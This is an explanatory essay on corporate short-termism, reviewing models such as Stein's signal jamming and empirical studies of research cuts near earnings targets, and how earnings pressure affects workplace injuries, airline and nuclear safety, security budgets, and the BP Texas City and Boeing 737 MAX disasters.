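Fast-food chains appear to follow this logic. Franchisees, who own much of the long-term value of their restaurants, pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest. Managers of the chain's own restaurants, who don't own that value, typically receive no bonus for sales or profit. A large bonus might lead them to run the restaurant down. However, chains could have other reasons for paying managers a flat salary.

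The share price rewards a chief executive for whatever investors can measure. Shareholders can't stop the market from reacting to a good quarter, but they can lower π, which reduces how much the executive gains from the reaction. Otherwise we should expect the company to invest too much in what investors can see and too little in what they can't. An AI lab might likewise favor safety work that outsiders can count over work they can't.

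### Growth or margins

What investors watch can change over time, and managers may be partly responsible. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a manager who divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins, for example by cutting costs. Investors see sales and margins but not how the manager divided the effort. They use both results to judge the manager's ability, which shows most clearly in the work the manager is concentrating on. Similarly, a teacher can't learn much about a student's general ability from poor French if the student has been taking Spanish.

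Investors who think a company is pursuing growth are therefore right to pay more attention to its sales. In one of Aghion and Stein's numerical cases, when growth and margins are equally worthwhile, these investors raise their profit forecast by 0.55 for each extra unit of profit from sales and by 0.10 for each extra unit from margins. If they think the company is working on margins, the two numbers are reversed. In either case, a manager who wants a high share price has a reason to do what investors expect, and doing so proves them right.

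Let q be the profit from an hour spent on growth divided by the profit from an hour spent on margins. A manager who ignored the share price would choose growth when q is above 1 and margins when it is below 1. In the same numerical case, if the manager is about to sell all their shares, investors' expectation of either strategy can be self-fulfilling while q is between 0.71 and 1.41. Aghion and Stein assume that investors keep their old expectation for as long as it remains self-fulfilling. A company that starts with growth therefore sticks to it until q falls to 0.71, when an hour spent on growth earns only 71 cents for every dollar from an hour spent on margins. It then switches entirely to margins. Unmet demand builds up until q passes 1.41, and the company switches back to growth.

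Aghion and Stein think investors couldn't trust a manager who announces a change of plan if the manager has some idea of how the year will turn out. A manager who expects unusually good sales would announce a growth strategy to get more credit for them, even when cutting costs would be better for the company.

Owners also can't easily remove the pressure by forbidding managers to sell shares. Managers need a stake in the company so that they have a reason to maintain its assets, but they sometimes need cash before the long-term results arrive. Shares they can never sell early are worth less to them, so owners may accept some distortion in return for better upkeep. Aghion and Stein note that executives can typically exercise their ten-year stock options freely after four or five years.

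Their main illustration is Amazon. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders in the 2001 annual report that the company had focused only on growth for four years, then almost exclusively on lowering costs for almost two, before it could afford to balance them. Analysts changed their emphasis too. In February 1999, a Bear Stearns analyst wrote that gross margin was very important for traditional retailers but not for online ones. In March 2001, a Lehman Brothers analyst wrote that Amazon clearly needed to increase its gross margins.

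The story would look much the same if Amazon had changed strategy at the right moment and the analysts had followed. Aghion and Stein recognize that the kind of evidence their theory needs is ambiguous in this way. They propose checking whether companies follow investors' preferences more closely when their managers care more about the current share price, but they knew of no study that had done so.

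If they are right, a company can be short-termist even while it spends heavily. A company that investors value for its growth might spend a lot on winning customers, report large losses, and still neglect work that would benefit it later. To guess what it is neglecting, we need to know which headline metric its investors watch and what that metric leaves out.

The table lists the distortion for each combination of what investors see and don't see, assuming that managers care enough about today's share price.

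| Investors see | Investors don't see | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested and its quality | Nothing relevant | None |
| Quality of the firm's projects | Amount invested | Too little investment |
| Amount invested | Quality | Too much investment |
| A rough figure for the amount | Quality | Too much if the figure is fairly accurate, too little if it is poor |
| Earnings | Amount invested, and whether a setback is temporary | Too little investment, though the cuts can reveal which firms are sound |
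| Results of one task | Results of another task | Too much effort on the measured task, too little on the other |
| Sales and margins | How the manager divides effort between them | Too much effort on whichever one investors expect the manager to pursue |

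## Do managers really cut research and other hidden investment to meet targets?

Stein warned that company accounts would not reveal the cuts he described, but researchers can ask the people who would make them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. They asked what a company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of the executives said it would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if that reduced value slightly. Only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions.

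Economists call it "real earnings management" when a firm meets an earnings target by changing what it does, such as cutting research, rather than by changing its accounts. One executive said this was appealing because auditors can question a company's accounting policies but can't easily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so executives may have been readier to admit to trimming a budget than to adjusting the accounts.

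### A good project at a bad time

Graham and colleagues also described an imaginary project to the executives. It returned 16% a year when the company's investors required 12%, and it was no riskier than the rest of the business. Taking it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts, who publish profit forecasts for investors, expected earnings of $1.90 a share. The executives gave the probability that their company would take the project, depending on how much it was about to earn.

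| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead | Executives who put the probability at 40% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% | 45% |

The 59% is the average probability that executives gave of their company accepting the project, not the share who would accept it. About a third thought their company more likely to refuse than accept if the project would make it miss the forecast, compared with 13% if it could accept and still meet the forecast. Executives at technology companies were more reluctant, giving an average probability of 51% when the project would cause a miss, compared with 61% at other companies.

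Managers' willingness to accept the project dropped sharply at the target and didn't recover when the company was going to miss by 50 cents anyway. Stein's model doesn't predict the drop. In that model, each dollar of earnings moves the share price by the same amount, so a manager would be equally reluctant in all four cases. If managers cared only about reaching the target, they would hesitate in the second case, as they did, but relax once the target was out of reach. Graham and colleagues were surprised, because they had expected more managers to accept the project at that point.

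The sacrifice in the question is small. If the project paid off after a year, refusing it would cost the company about $36,000 for every $1 million it would have invested. The answers therefore suggest that many companies sometimes have a hurdle rate above 16%, but they don't show whether it ever reaches the 52% in the worked example of Stein's model. When Graham and colleagues asked how much value a company would give up to avoid uneven earnings, 52% of executives said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did. That comparison is hard to check because the answers they had collected were "small", "moderate" and "large", not sums of money.

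Their explanations for the behavior come close to signal jamming. Several finance chiefs told the interviewers to assume that every company manages its earnings. Investors know this, so they expect a healthy company to find the extra cent or two it needs to meet its target. If it can't, they suspect that it has already used up whatever it had to spare. As one finance chief put it, "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". A company that refused to manage its earnings would then look unhealthy, much like the honest manager's company in Stein's model.

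More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that managers want to hit targets partly to protect their own reputations. This fits Holmstrom's theory of careers better than an explanation based on selling shares. Few thought bonuses mattered much, although people may not like to admit that they do.

All this evidence comes from what executives say they would do. Only about 10% of those approached responded, and some may have repeated what they learned in business school. But people rarely exaggerate how much of their employer's money they would waste, so the true figures could be higher.

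### Companies that only just make it

If managers cut spending to reach a target, companies that have barely reached one should be spending unusually little. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for this pattern among companies that narrowly avoided a loss. The sample covered 21,758 company-years from 4,252 US companies between 1987 and 2001. In 503 of those company-years, the company made a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets.

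Roychowdhury estimated how much each company would normally spend on research, advertising, sales and administration, given its industry, the year and its sales the year before. The estimate uses the previous year's sales because a company that had raised its current sales with discounts would otherwise appear to be underspending. The barely profitable companies spent less than normal. The shortfall was 5.9% of assets compared with all other companies, and 1.8% compared only with companies whose profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets. The smaller figure is the better guide because that comparison leaves out companies that were thriving or collapsing.

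They also appeared to be making more goods than they could sell. Spreading a factory's fixed costs over more units lowers the reported cost of each unit and raises the reported profit on those sold, although the company then has to store the rest.

Sensible economizing in a bad year does not easily explain why barely profitable companies spent so little. Companies with small losses were presumably having an equally bad year, but most groups of them did not show such low spending. Of the other 29 profit bands that Roychowdhury examined, only two, both loss-making, had spending significantly below the rest. Some barely profitable companies may still have always spent little, for example because they compete on price and have no use for a large research budget.

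Share ownership also appears to affect whether managers cut research. Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could turn a fall in earnings into a rise by cutting research. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held more of the shares. They were significantly more likely to make it when a very large proportion of the shares belonged to institutions that traded often and bought shares whose prices were already rising. In Stein's model, well-informed owners help because they can tell a research cut from a real improvement. The model assumes that share prices are right, so it doesn't account for owners who chase rising prices. Bushee's finding about those owners fits the theory of inefficient share prices better than it fits signal jamming.

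*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) provides the most detailed comparison, covering about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. Their annual profits cluster at or just above analysts' forecasts, and surprisingly few fall just below. Research spending grew by 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at companies that just missed it. Growth in new patents over the following four years was also 23% lower at the companies that just met it. Patents are a useful check because relabeling research costs alone wouldn't produce the same pattern.

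Managers had reason to care whether they met the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies just met it earned 3.6% more than those whose companies just missed. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, compared with an average departure rate of 12.3%. Their companies' shares returned 4.4 percentage points more in the ten days around the announcement.

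Terry uses the 4.4-point gap to detect cuts, not to measure the effect of meeting a target, and it doesn't show how much a typical company cuts. Suppose two companies are both heading for a narrow miss. One cuts research and lands on the forecast, while the other leaves its research alone and misses. Comparing the two sorts companies by whether they made the cut. The gap could also understate the cuts. If every company trims its research a little because it might otherwise miss, the trimming cancels out when we compare companies on either side of the target. In Stein's model, all managers in the same position borrow the same amount, so this comparison would show no gap.

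### When managers have more to gain from today's price

A better test would change how much managers care about the current share price without changing their investment opportunities. Executive pay sometimes does this. Companies often give their chief executive shares or options that can't be sold or used until they "vest", typically several years later. The vesting date depends on a grant made long before anyone knew what investment opportunities the company would have. In Stein's terms, vesting raises π, the weight the manager puts on the current share price, for reasons unrelated to this year's projects.

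Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) used these dates and found that companies invested less in research when more of the chief executive's shares and options were about to vest. Ladika and Sautner (2020) studied a change in accounting rules that led many companies to let executives use their options earlier than planned. The companies did this to avoid recording an expense, not because their prospects had changed, and their chief executives then cut investment. Aghamolla and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that myopia leads to underinvestment. The two studies support Stein more directly than the comparisons around targets do, because his model itself predicts that a higher π means deeper cuts.

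A company that buys back its own shares divides its profit among fewer of them, which can lift earnings per share above the forecast. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) compared companies that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback with companies that would have just met it. Chance largely determines which side of the forecast such companies fall on. Those about to miss bought back more shares and also reduced investment and employment. Because buybacks have to be funded, this is evidence of what companies will give up to reach a target, but it doesn't show that managers hide cuts inside ordinary costs.

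Stein also predicts deeper cuts where the news weight, α₀, is higher, meaning that investors treat current earnings as a better guide to the future. Aghamolla and colleagues found some evidence of this in their study of the 2003 mutual fund scandal. Companies under selling pressure were more likely to reach forecasts by cutting research, but the link was weaker where analysts disagreed more about future earnings. Investors put less weight on earnings that are hard to predict, so managers gain less by raising them.

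That result also fits the interpretation Aghamolla and colleagues prefer, in which research cuts signal to investors which companies are sound. Investors learn nothing from cuts made for signal jamming, but both kinds can occur together. Aghamolla and colleagues measured ordinary short-term pressure separately, using a 2004 rule that made some funds report their holdings more often. They found that this pressure increased research cuts by itself and strengthened the effect of the scandal. Managers who care more about today's share price have more reason to cut research for either purpose.

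If the signaling account is right, strong performance after a company cuts research to meet a forecast doesn't show that the cuts were harmless, because sound companies may have been the most willing to make them. Terry finds a related pattern in a model without signaling. Companies with good prospects have large research budgets, which are relatively easy to trim by enough to reach the forecast, so good companies end up among those that just meet it.

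### Where is the long-run damage?

People have complained about short-termism since at least the 1980s. The economist Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that if the complaints had been right, the damage should have shown up by now. Decades of neglected investment should have reduced American companies' profits, which have instead been high. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns by funding the good long-term projects that listed companies turned down, but in general they have not. The legal scholar Mark Roe adds that research spending has grown as a share of the US economy, and that stock markets have placed very high values on technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

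These facts are hard to reconcile with severe and general short-termism, but they are less of a problem for Stein's model than they seem. A company that approves only projects returning 52% will report a high average return on what it invests, so high profitability doesn't show that managers are taking every good project. Venture capital funds also couldn't have funded much of the investment Stein had in mind, because a start-up can't service another company's ovens or look after its clients. And research might have grown even faster without the pressure.

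The measured losses from short-termism are modest, which is the more serious problem for the theory. According to Aghamolla and colleagues, several studies show that pressure reduces investment, but few show that companies lose much long-run value as a result. They cite Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), who found modest losses of this kind.

Terry fits a model to companies' sales, profits, research and forecast errors, and estimates that without short-term pressure, annual US economic growth would be 4.7 basis points higher (2.047% instead of 2%). After 30 years the economy would be about 1.4% larger. A difference that small would not be noticeable in national statistics, so the lack of visible damage is little evidence either way about Terry's estimate, though it does count against the claim that short-termism has crippled the economy.

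The estimated loss ranged from 1.8 to 6.0 basis points a year across twelve variations of the model. Terry (2017), an early draft of the same work, put it at 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points), about twice the published figure.

### Managers who spend too much

In Terry's model, short-term pressure also makes companies more valuable, which is awkward for critics of the stock market. The model's managers enjoy running research projects, for the prestige or because research makes their company bigger. Left alone, they would spend too much on research, so the board penalizes them for missing profit forecasts. This applies Jensen's complaint about managers who love expansion to research.

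Terry (2022), a later draft, explains the idea with a simple version of the model. Let φ be the manager's private benefit from each dollar of research, L the penalty for missing the forecast, and f the amount by which an extra dollar of research raises the chance of a miss. The manager keeps spending until

1 − φ + L·f = the present value of what the last dollar of research returns

The company's value is highest when the right-hand side equals 1. Suppose φ is 0.09, close to Terry's estimate. Without a penalty, a dollar of research feels to the manager as if it costs 91 cents, so the manager keeps spending until the last dollar returns only 91 cents. Suppose also that another $1 million of research raises the chance of a miss by one percentage point. A penalty that matters to the manager as much as $9 million of the company's value then adds 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the left-hand side, which removes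 the bias. In this model too, analysts correctly forecast the lower research budget, but half of all companies still miss the forecast because profits also depend on luck.

In the full model the board can't be so precise, because managers know some of the luck in their profits before analysts do. Managers can leave research alone in most years and cut it suddenly when they are close to the target, which is wasteful. So the board settles for a milder penalty, which adds about 2.4 cents to the cost of each research dollar and offsets roughly a quarter of the bias. If boards dropped the penalty, the average company would lose 1.25% of its value.

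The economy as a whole would still gain from the extra research, since other companies can build on one company's discoveries and customers keep part of the benefit. On Terry's account, shareholders are right to want the pressure to meet targets, and most of the loss falls on other people. Individual cuts made to hit a target can still be short-sighted, but the average company isn't investing too little to serve its own interests.

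How credible this is depends on where the pressure comes from. Terry infers managers' fondness for research from how tightly profits cluster around forecasts and how research moves with sales and profits. This inference assumes that boards choose the pressure in order to restrain managers. If the stock market imposes it instead, as in Stein's model, profits could cluster in the same way at companies whose managers have no such fondness, and removing the pressure would make those companies more valuable. Terry accepts that capital markets probably account for some of the pressure, but we can't determine how much from the clustering alone.

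A related argument is that companies mostly cut research that wasn't worth doing. In Stein's model, managers give up their worst projects first. When Terry assumed that managers know more than outsiders about the quality of their projects, the estimated loss of growth fell by half, to 2.3 basis points. Some loss remained because companies with better projects also had bigger budgets to cut. None of these studies shows which projects managers cancelled. The drop in patents suggests that some of the lost research would have produced something, though a patent may be worth very little.

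### Research budgets are the visible part

Nearly all of this evidence concerns spending that companies report. Investors can look up a company's research budget, and economists can find cuts made to reach a target even years later. Signal jamming concerns cuts to spending that outsiders can't separate from ordinary costs, so these studies test it only indirectly.

These findings do show that managers near a target or about to sell shares cut research even though investors can see how much they spend. Bebchuk and Stole's model, in which investors see the amount invested but not its quality, instead predicts too much investment. Investors presumably can't tell whether the research that was cut was any good, while the extra profit is certain. Liang's estimate that listed companies overinvest in research on average could still be right, since a company might spend heavily in most years and cut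 back when it was about to miss a target.

Some of the figures allow a rough comparison between more and less visible spending. Terry found that sales and administrative spending, which includes advertising and many other costs that outsiders can't easily tell apart, grew 3.5 percentage points less at companies that just met forecasts than at companies that just missed. Relative to how much each kind of spending normally varies, this gap is slightly larger than the one for research, but the difference is too small to confirm that managers cut less visible spending more. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment was 2 points lower, which could be chance. Stein would expect managers to spare equipment because investors can see it, but they may also spare it because cutting it raises this year's profit very little.

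Roychowdhury's results support the same conclusion. Research accounted for only about a seventh of the 5.9% shortfall at barely profitable companies, and even that part was only marginally statistically significant. Most of the shortfall was in advertising, sales and administration. Those budgets include hidden investment, such as staff training and maintenance, but also plenty of ordinary overhead that a struggling company might be right to cut.

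None of these spending figures would show a shift of researchers from slow projects to quick ones. Such shifts might help explain why growth in patents fell by so much more than growth in research spending at companies that just met forecasts. But the two figures measure different things, and Terry had patent data for only about a third as many company-years. If managers will cut a budget that investors can look up, they have at least as much reason to change how they use it, since anyone is less likely to notice.

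## Is spending that prevents accidents cut more easily?

Suppose one factory has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and another has a 2% chance. The safer factory has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the other has an 82% chance. An investor who owned one of them without knowing which would be only 52.5% confident that it was the safer one after ten accident-free years. It would take about 290 accident-free years to become 95% confident.

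The benefit of extra safety shows only as accidents that do not happen. In Stein's model, a cut predictably lowers earnings the next year. By contrast, a factory that cuts safety spending saves money every year, and in most years nothing else changes.

Suppose the riskier factory saves $1 million a year by skimping on maintenance, and an accident would cost it $200 million. The extra 1% risk costs $2 million a year on average, twice what the factory saves. But a manager who runs the factory for five years has a 90% chance of leaving with $5 million of extra profit and no accident. If there is an accident, nobody can be sure that better maintenance would have prevented it, since the safer factory has accidents too.

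The manager in Stein's model cares about average results, so would not make this cut just because accidents are rare. If the accident came in the same year as the saving, the cut would save $1 million but lose an average of $2 million, and both earnings and the share price would be lower on average. The cut becomes more tempting if the danger builds up slowly, because the manager may sell shares or change jobs before the worn parts fail. It also becomes more tempting if the company is worth less than the accident would cost. A company worth $80 million can't lose $200 million, so the extra risk costs its owners at most $800,000 a year, less than they save. Managers' losses may be limited too, since they usually lose at most their job and the value of their shares.

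Safety spending is also hard for outsiders to see. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, report that companies don't generally track it, so there are no systematic estimates. But the oil and gas driller Patterson-UTI estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 32% of its selling, general and administrative expenses.

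Much of what a company spends on safety is time. Workers sit on safety committees instead of producing things, and machines stand idle until someone repairs them. The aluminum company Alcoa limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. If managers had quietly stopped enforcing that limit, Alcoa's accounts would not have shown it.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

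Economists can learn more from ordinary workplace injuries than from disasters, because injuries are much more common. A workplace with 353 employees, the average in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, would have about 15 injuries a year at the average rate. Economists can detect a 10% increase across thousands of workplaces, though it would be impossible to notice at just one.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury reports sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, with the parent companies' earnings. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly reports from workplaces belonging to 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. At companies that had met analysts' forecasts exactly or beaten them by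 no more than two cents a share, the median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that had missed or comfortably beaten their forecasts. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Financial difficulty doesn't easily explain the gap, because the companies that missed their forecasts were presumably doing worse. Caskey and Ozel found two more likely reasons. At companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending per employee was unusually low. This spending includes training and supervision, but also much that is unrelated to safety. Injuries at these companies were also higher where each employee produced more. Employees can produce more by hurrying, which leads them to skip precautions, or by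 working longer hours, which tires them.

Making people work faster fits Stein's idea of borrowing from future earnings, although it is not a spending cut. The company gets more output this quarter, but its costs rise later if injuries make recruiting harder or lead workers to demand higher wages.

Another possibility is that a rush of orders both lifted earnings to the forecast and caused the injuries. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose with world metal prices. Stopping work to make a mine safer costs more when the metal is worth more. A rush of orders could explain some of the extra injuries at companies that just met forecasts, but it doesn't obviously explain why injuries were higher where those companies had cut spending.

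Other research points the same way. In a 2020 study described by UCLA Anderson Review, safety improved over the two years after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, but their new owners planned to resell them and expected the next buyers to examine the safety record closely.

Attention from the stock market can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Analysts publish the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they also ask questions, which may help safety more than the forecasts harm it. Another possible explanation is that analysts prefer to follow well-run companies.

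### Companies that are short of cash

A company may cut safety spending because it has run out of money, whether or not its managers care about the share price. Cohn and Wardlaw examined this using 43,721 yearly reports from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Injuries were not linked to the company's debt in the same year or in later years, so they are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

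Cohn and Wardlaw did not think this was strong evidence of cause and effect, so they turned to three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Credit markets froze in 2007, and companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterwards struggled to replace them.
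- The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more money for their other businesses.

In each case, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that injuries fall by 8.4% to 11.9% when a company's cash flow rises by one standard deviation. The oil test covered only 19 producers, but an alternative explanation would have to account for the results from all three events.

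Charles and colleagues found the same thing in mining. Higher metal prices raised injuries overall, but injuries fell when price changes brought in more cash without making extra output more valuable. Pressure from lenders may have a similar effect to a shortage of cash. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans, which allowed lenders to demand cost cuts.

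None of this requires signal jamming, but the two problems are related. A company that could prove the value of its safety work to investors would find it easier to raise money for that work. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that serious accidents are too rare for companies to prove this value easily.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe seems to contradict these findings, since companies with more debt had fewer safety violations on record. However, the sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of money may cut safety in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule. If so, inspectors could record fewer violations even as the workplace got more dangerous.

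### Pollution near earnings targets

Companies can also save money by controlling pollution less carefully. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a 2022 study which found that US companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to their earnings forecasts than in quarters when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. A 2021 study of state-owned companies in China found that those under pressure to meet earnings targets emitted more toxic gas, apparently because they spent less on controlling it. Most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company, so even a patient owner might want to save this money. But this motive doesn't explain why emissions rise when earnings are close to the forecast.

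The gap for pollution is about the same size as Caskey and Ozel's 12% for injuries. Another study in the same review found that companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to break the law on pay, for example by denying workers overtime. Earnings pressure seems to affect many things that investors don't easily see, and its effect on safety doesn't seem unusually large. But these percentages measure different kinds of harm, and a small cut in one budget might do more damage than a large cut in another. We would need to compare the budgets to find out whether managers cut safety more readily than other hidden spending, and companies rarely report what they spend on safety.

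### Airline profits and accidents

Airline accidents are much rarer than workplace injuries, so it takes decades of data to find out what affects them. Rose (1990), *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. On average, each had 1.35 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Rose tested whether an airline had fewer accidents after a profitable year. Because the test used the previous year's profits, the cost of the accidents could not explain the result.

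Rose found that when an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that good managers make their airlines both safe and profitable.

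The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and there was no clear link at the largest. Rose found a similar pattern in incidents (hazards that didn't end in an accident) reported between 1981 and 1986. At the smaller airlines, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but the largest airlines reported more incidents in more profitable years. This may not mean they were less safe in those years, since an airline that takes safety seriously may also report more of its incidents.

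Even with 30 years of data, Rose's main estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Earlier studies, which covered fewer years, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. If economists need this much data to detect an effect across a whole industry, investors can't judge one airline's safety by its recent accident record.

Rose found no increase in accident risk after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978. But Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), using a longer run of data in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been rising since deregulation.

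Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, proposed a different relationship between profit and safety after studying 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10% that profits were above or below the target, an accident was 7% less likely.

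A shortage of cash can't explain this, because airlines far below their targets were safer than those that had nearly reached them. The pattern is closer to what Caskey and Ozel found than to the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which executives were still reluctant to fund a good project when their company was certain to miss its target.

Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety to reach a target. He thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, perhaps without realizing it. In Stein's model, by contrast, managers know exactly what they are giving up.

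### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities transferred about half of US nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the transfers.

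The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, which are a sign that something has gone wrong. They also had fewer fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Over the same period, these reactors produced more electricity, which one might expect to put more strain on them.

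Hausman (2014), in an article for the London School of Economics, suggests that safety improved because shutdowns became more expensive for the owners. A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built, so each day of operation at market prices earned a large profit. The old utilities lost less from a shutdown because regulators let them charge enough to cover their costs.

Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* after correcting what they saw as problems with the methods and data. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no statistically significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that the sales did no detectable harm is stronger than the evidence that they made the reactors safer.

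This is good evidence against the idea that owners who want more profit will always cut safety. It is weaker evidence about short-termism, because the sales gave owners more reason to care about next year's profits as well as this year's. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so Hausman assumes that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. But small failures cost the owner money immediately, so an owner might work hard to prevent them and still neglect a backup system needed only in an emergency.

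### How short-termism could shrink a security budget

Spending on computer security also produces averted harm. The Gordon–Loeb model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, is a standard way of working out how much a company should spend on it. Let v be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more, L the loss from a breach, and S(z) the chance of a breach after the company spends z. The company chooses z to make the following as large as possible:

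[v − S(z)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For the two broad types of S that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best budget is at most about 37% of the expected loss, vL.

For example, suppose a company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, so its expected loss is $10 million. Spending z million dollars reduces the chance to 10%/(1 + 0.4z). A budget of $2.5 million then minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss, and it halves the chance of a breach.

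Short-termism affects this budget if the loss comes a year after the spending. An owner who requires a 10% return would then spend $2.27 million. A manager with the 52% hurdle rate from Stein's worked example would spend $1.56 million, or 31% less. The annual chance of a breach would rise from 5.2% to 6.2%, which would cost the company more than the manager saves. The chance of ten years without a breach would fall only from 58% to 53%, so investors would struggle to detect the cut from the company's record.

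The example assumes that the manager knows how much each dollar reduces the risk. Security staff can rarely prove this, which makes their budget harder to defend when a company is about to miss its target.

### Two disasters explained afterwards

People who investigate a single disaster can find out what statistics leave out, such as who turned down a repair and why. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and blamed it partly on an explicit decision, prompted by pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. This is much like the baker's decision not to service the ovens.

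Investigators said much more about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. After 18 months of work, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that pressure over costs and deadlines had endangered passengers.

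Boeing was trying to catch up with a new model from its rival Airbus. Managers put countdown clocks for milestones such as the first flight in the conference room where the program's leaders met. The program's former general manager called the clocks "an excitement generator", but also told the committee's staff that there was a schedule to meet. After the plane's first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded its chief project engineer with restricted stock options.

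Some engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed, a backup system that estimates a plane's speed from other data and can help pilots notice a failed sensor. Boeing already used it on the 787. According to an engineer's internal complaint, managers heard the proposal three times and rejected it because of the cost and the possible need for more pilot training. One of Boeing's goals was for pilots of the previous 737 model to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Airlines could easily put a price on that training but would have found it harder to judge how much safety they lost without the backup.

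Synthetic airspeed might have given the pilots in Indonesia another clue. It would probably have made less difference in Ethiopia, where the pilots correctly diagnosed the problem and still couldn't save the plane. Cost pressure was one cause among several. The committee's staff also blamed wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, information that Boeing withheld, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

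Investigators also choose their cases because something went wrong. Many programs that produced safe planes presumably had tight deadlines and managers who rejected engineers' ideas, but no committee has examined their records as closely. To estimate the effect of cost pressure on crash risk, we would need to know how often companies under the same pressure avoided crashes. Rose and Madsen could make that kind of comparison because they also counted the years without accidents.

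### What protects safety budgets

Safety budgets seem to hold up better when poor safety costs the company money soon, not only after a disaster. Caskey and Ozel found three examples among companies that just met forecasts. Injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a strong union presence, since unions negotiate and help enforce safety rules. They were 4.8% lower in states where insurance against workers' injuries was expensive. They were also lower at companies that relied heavily on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

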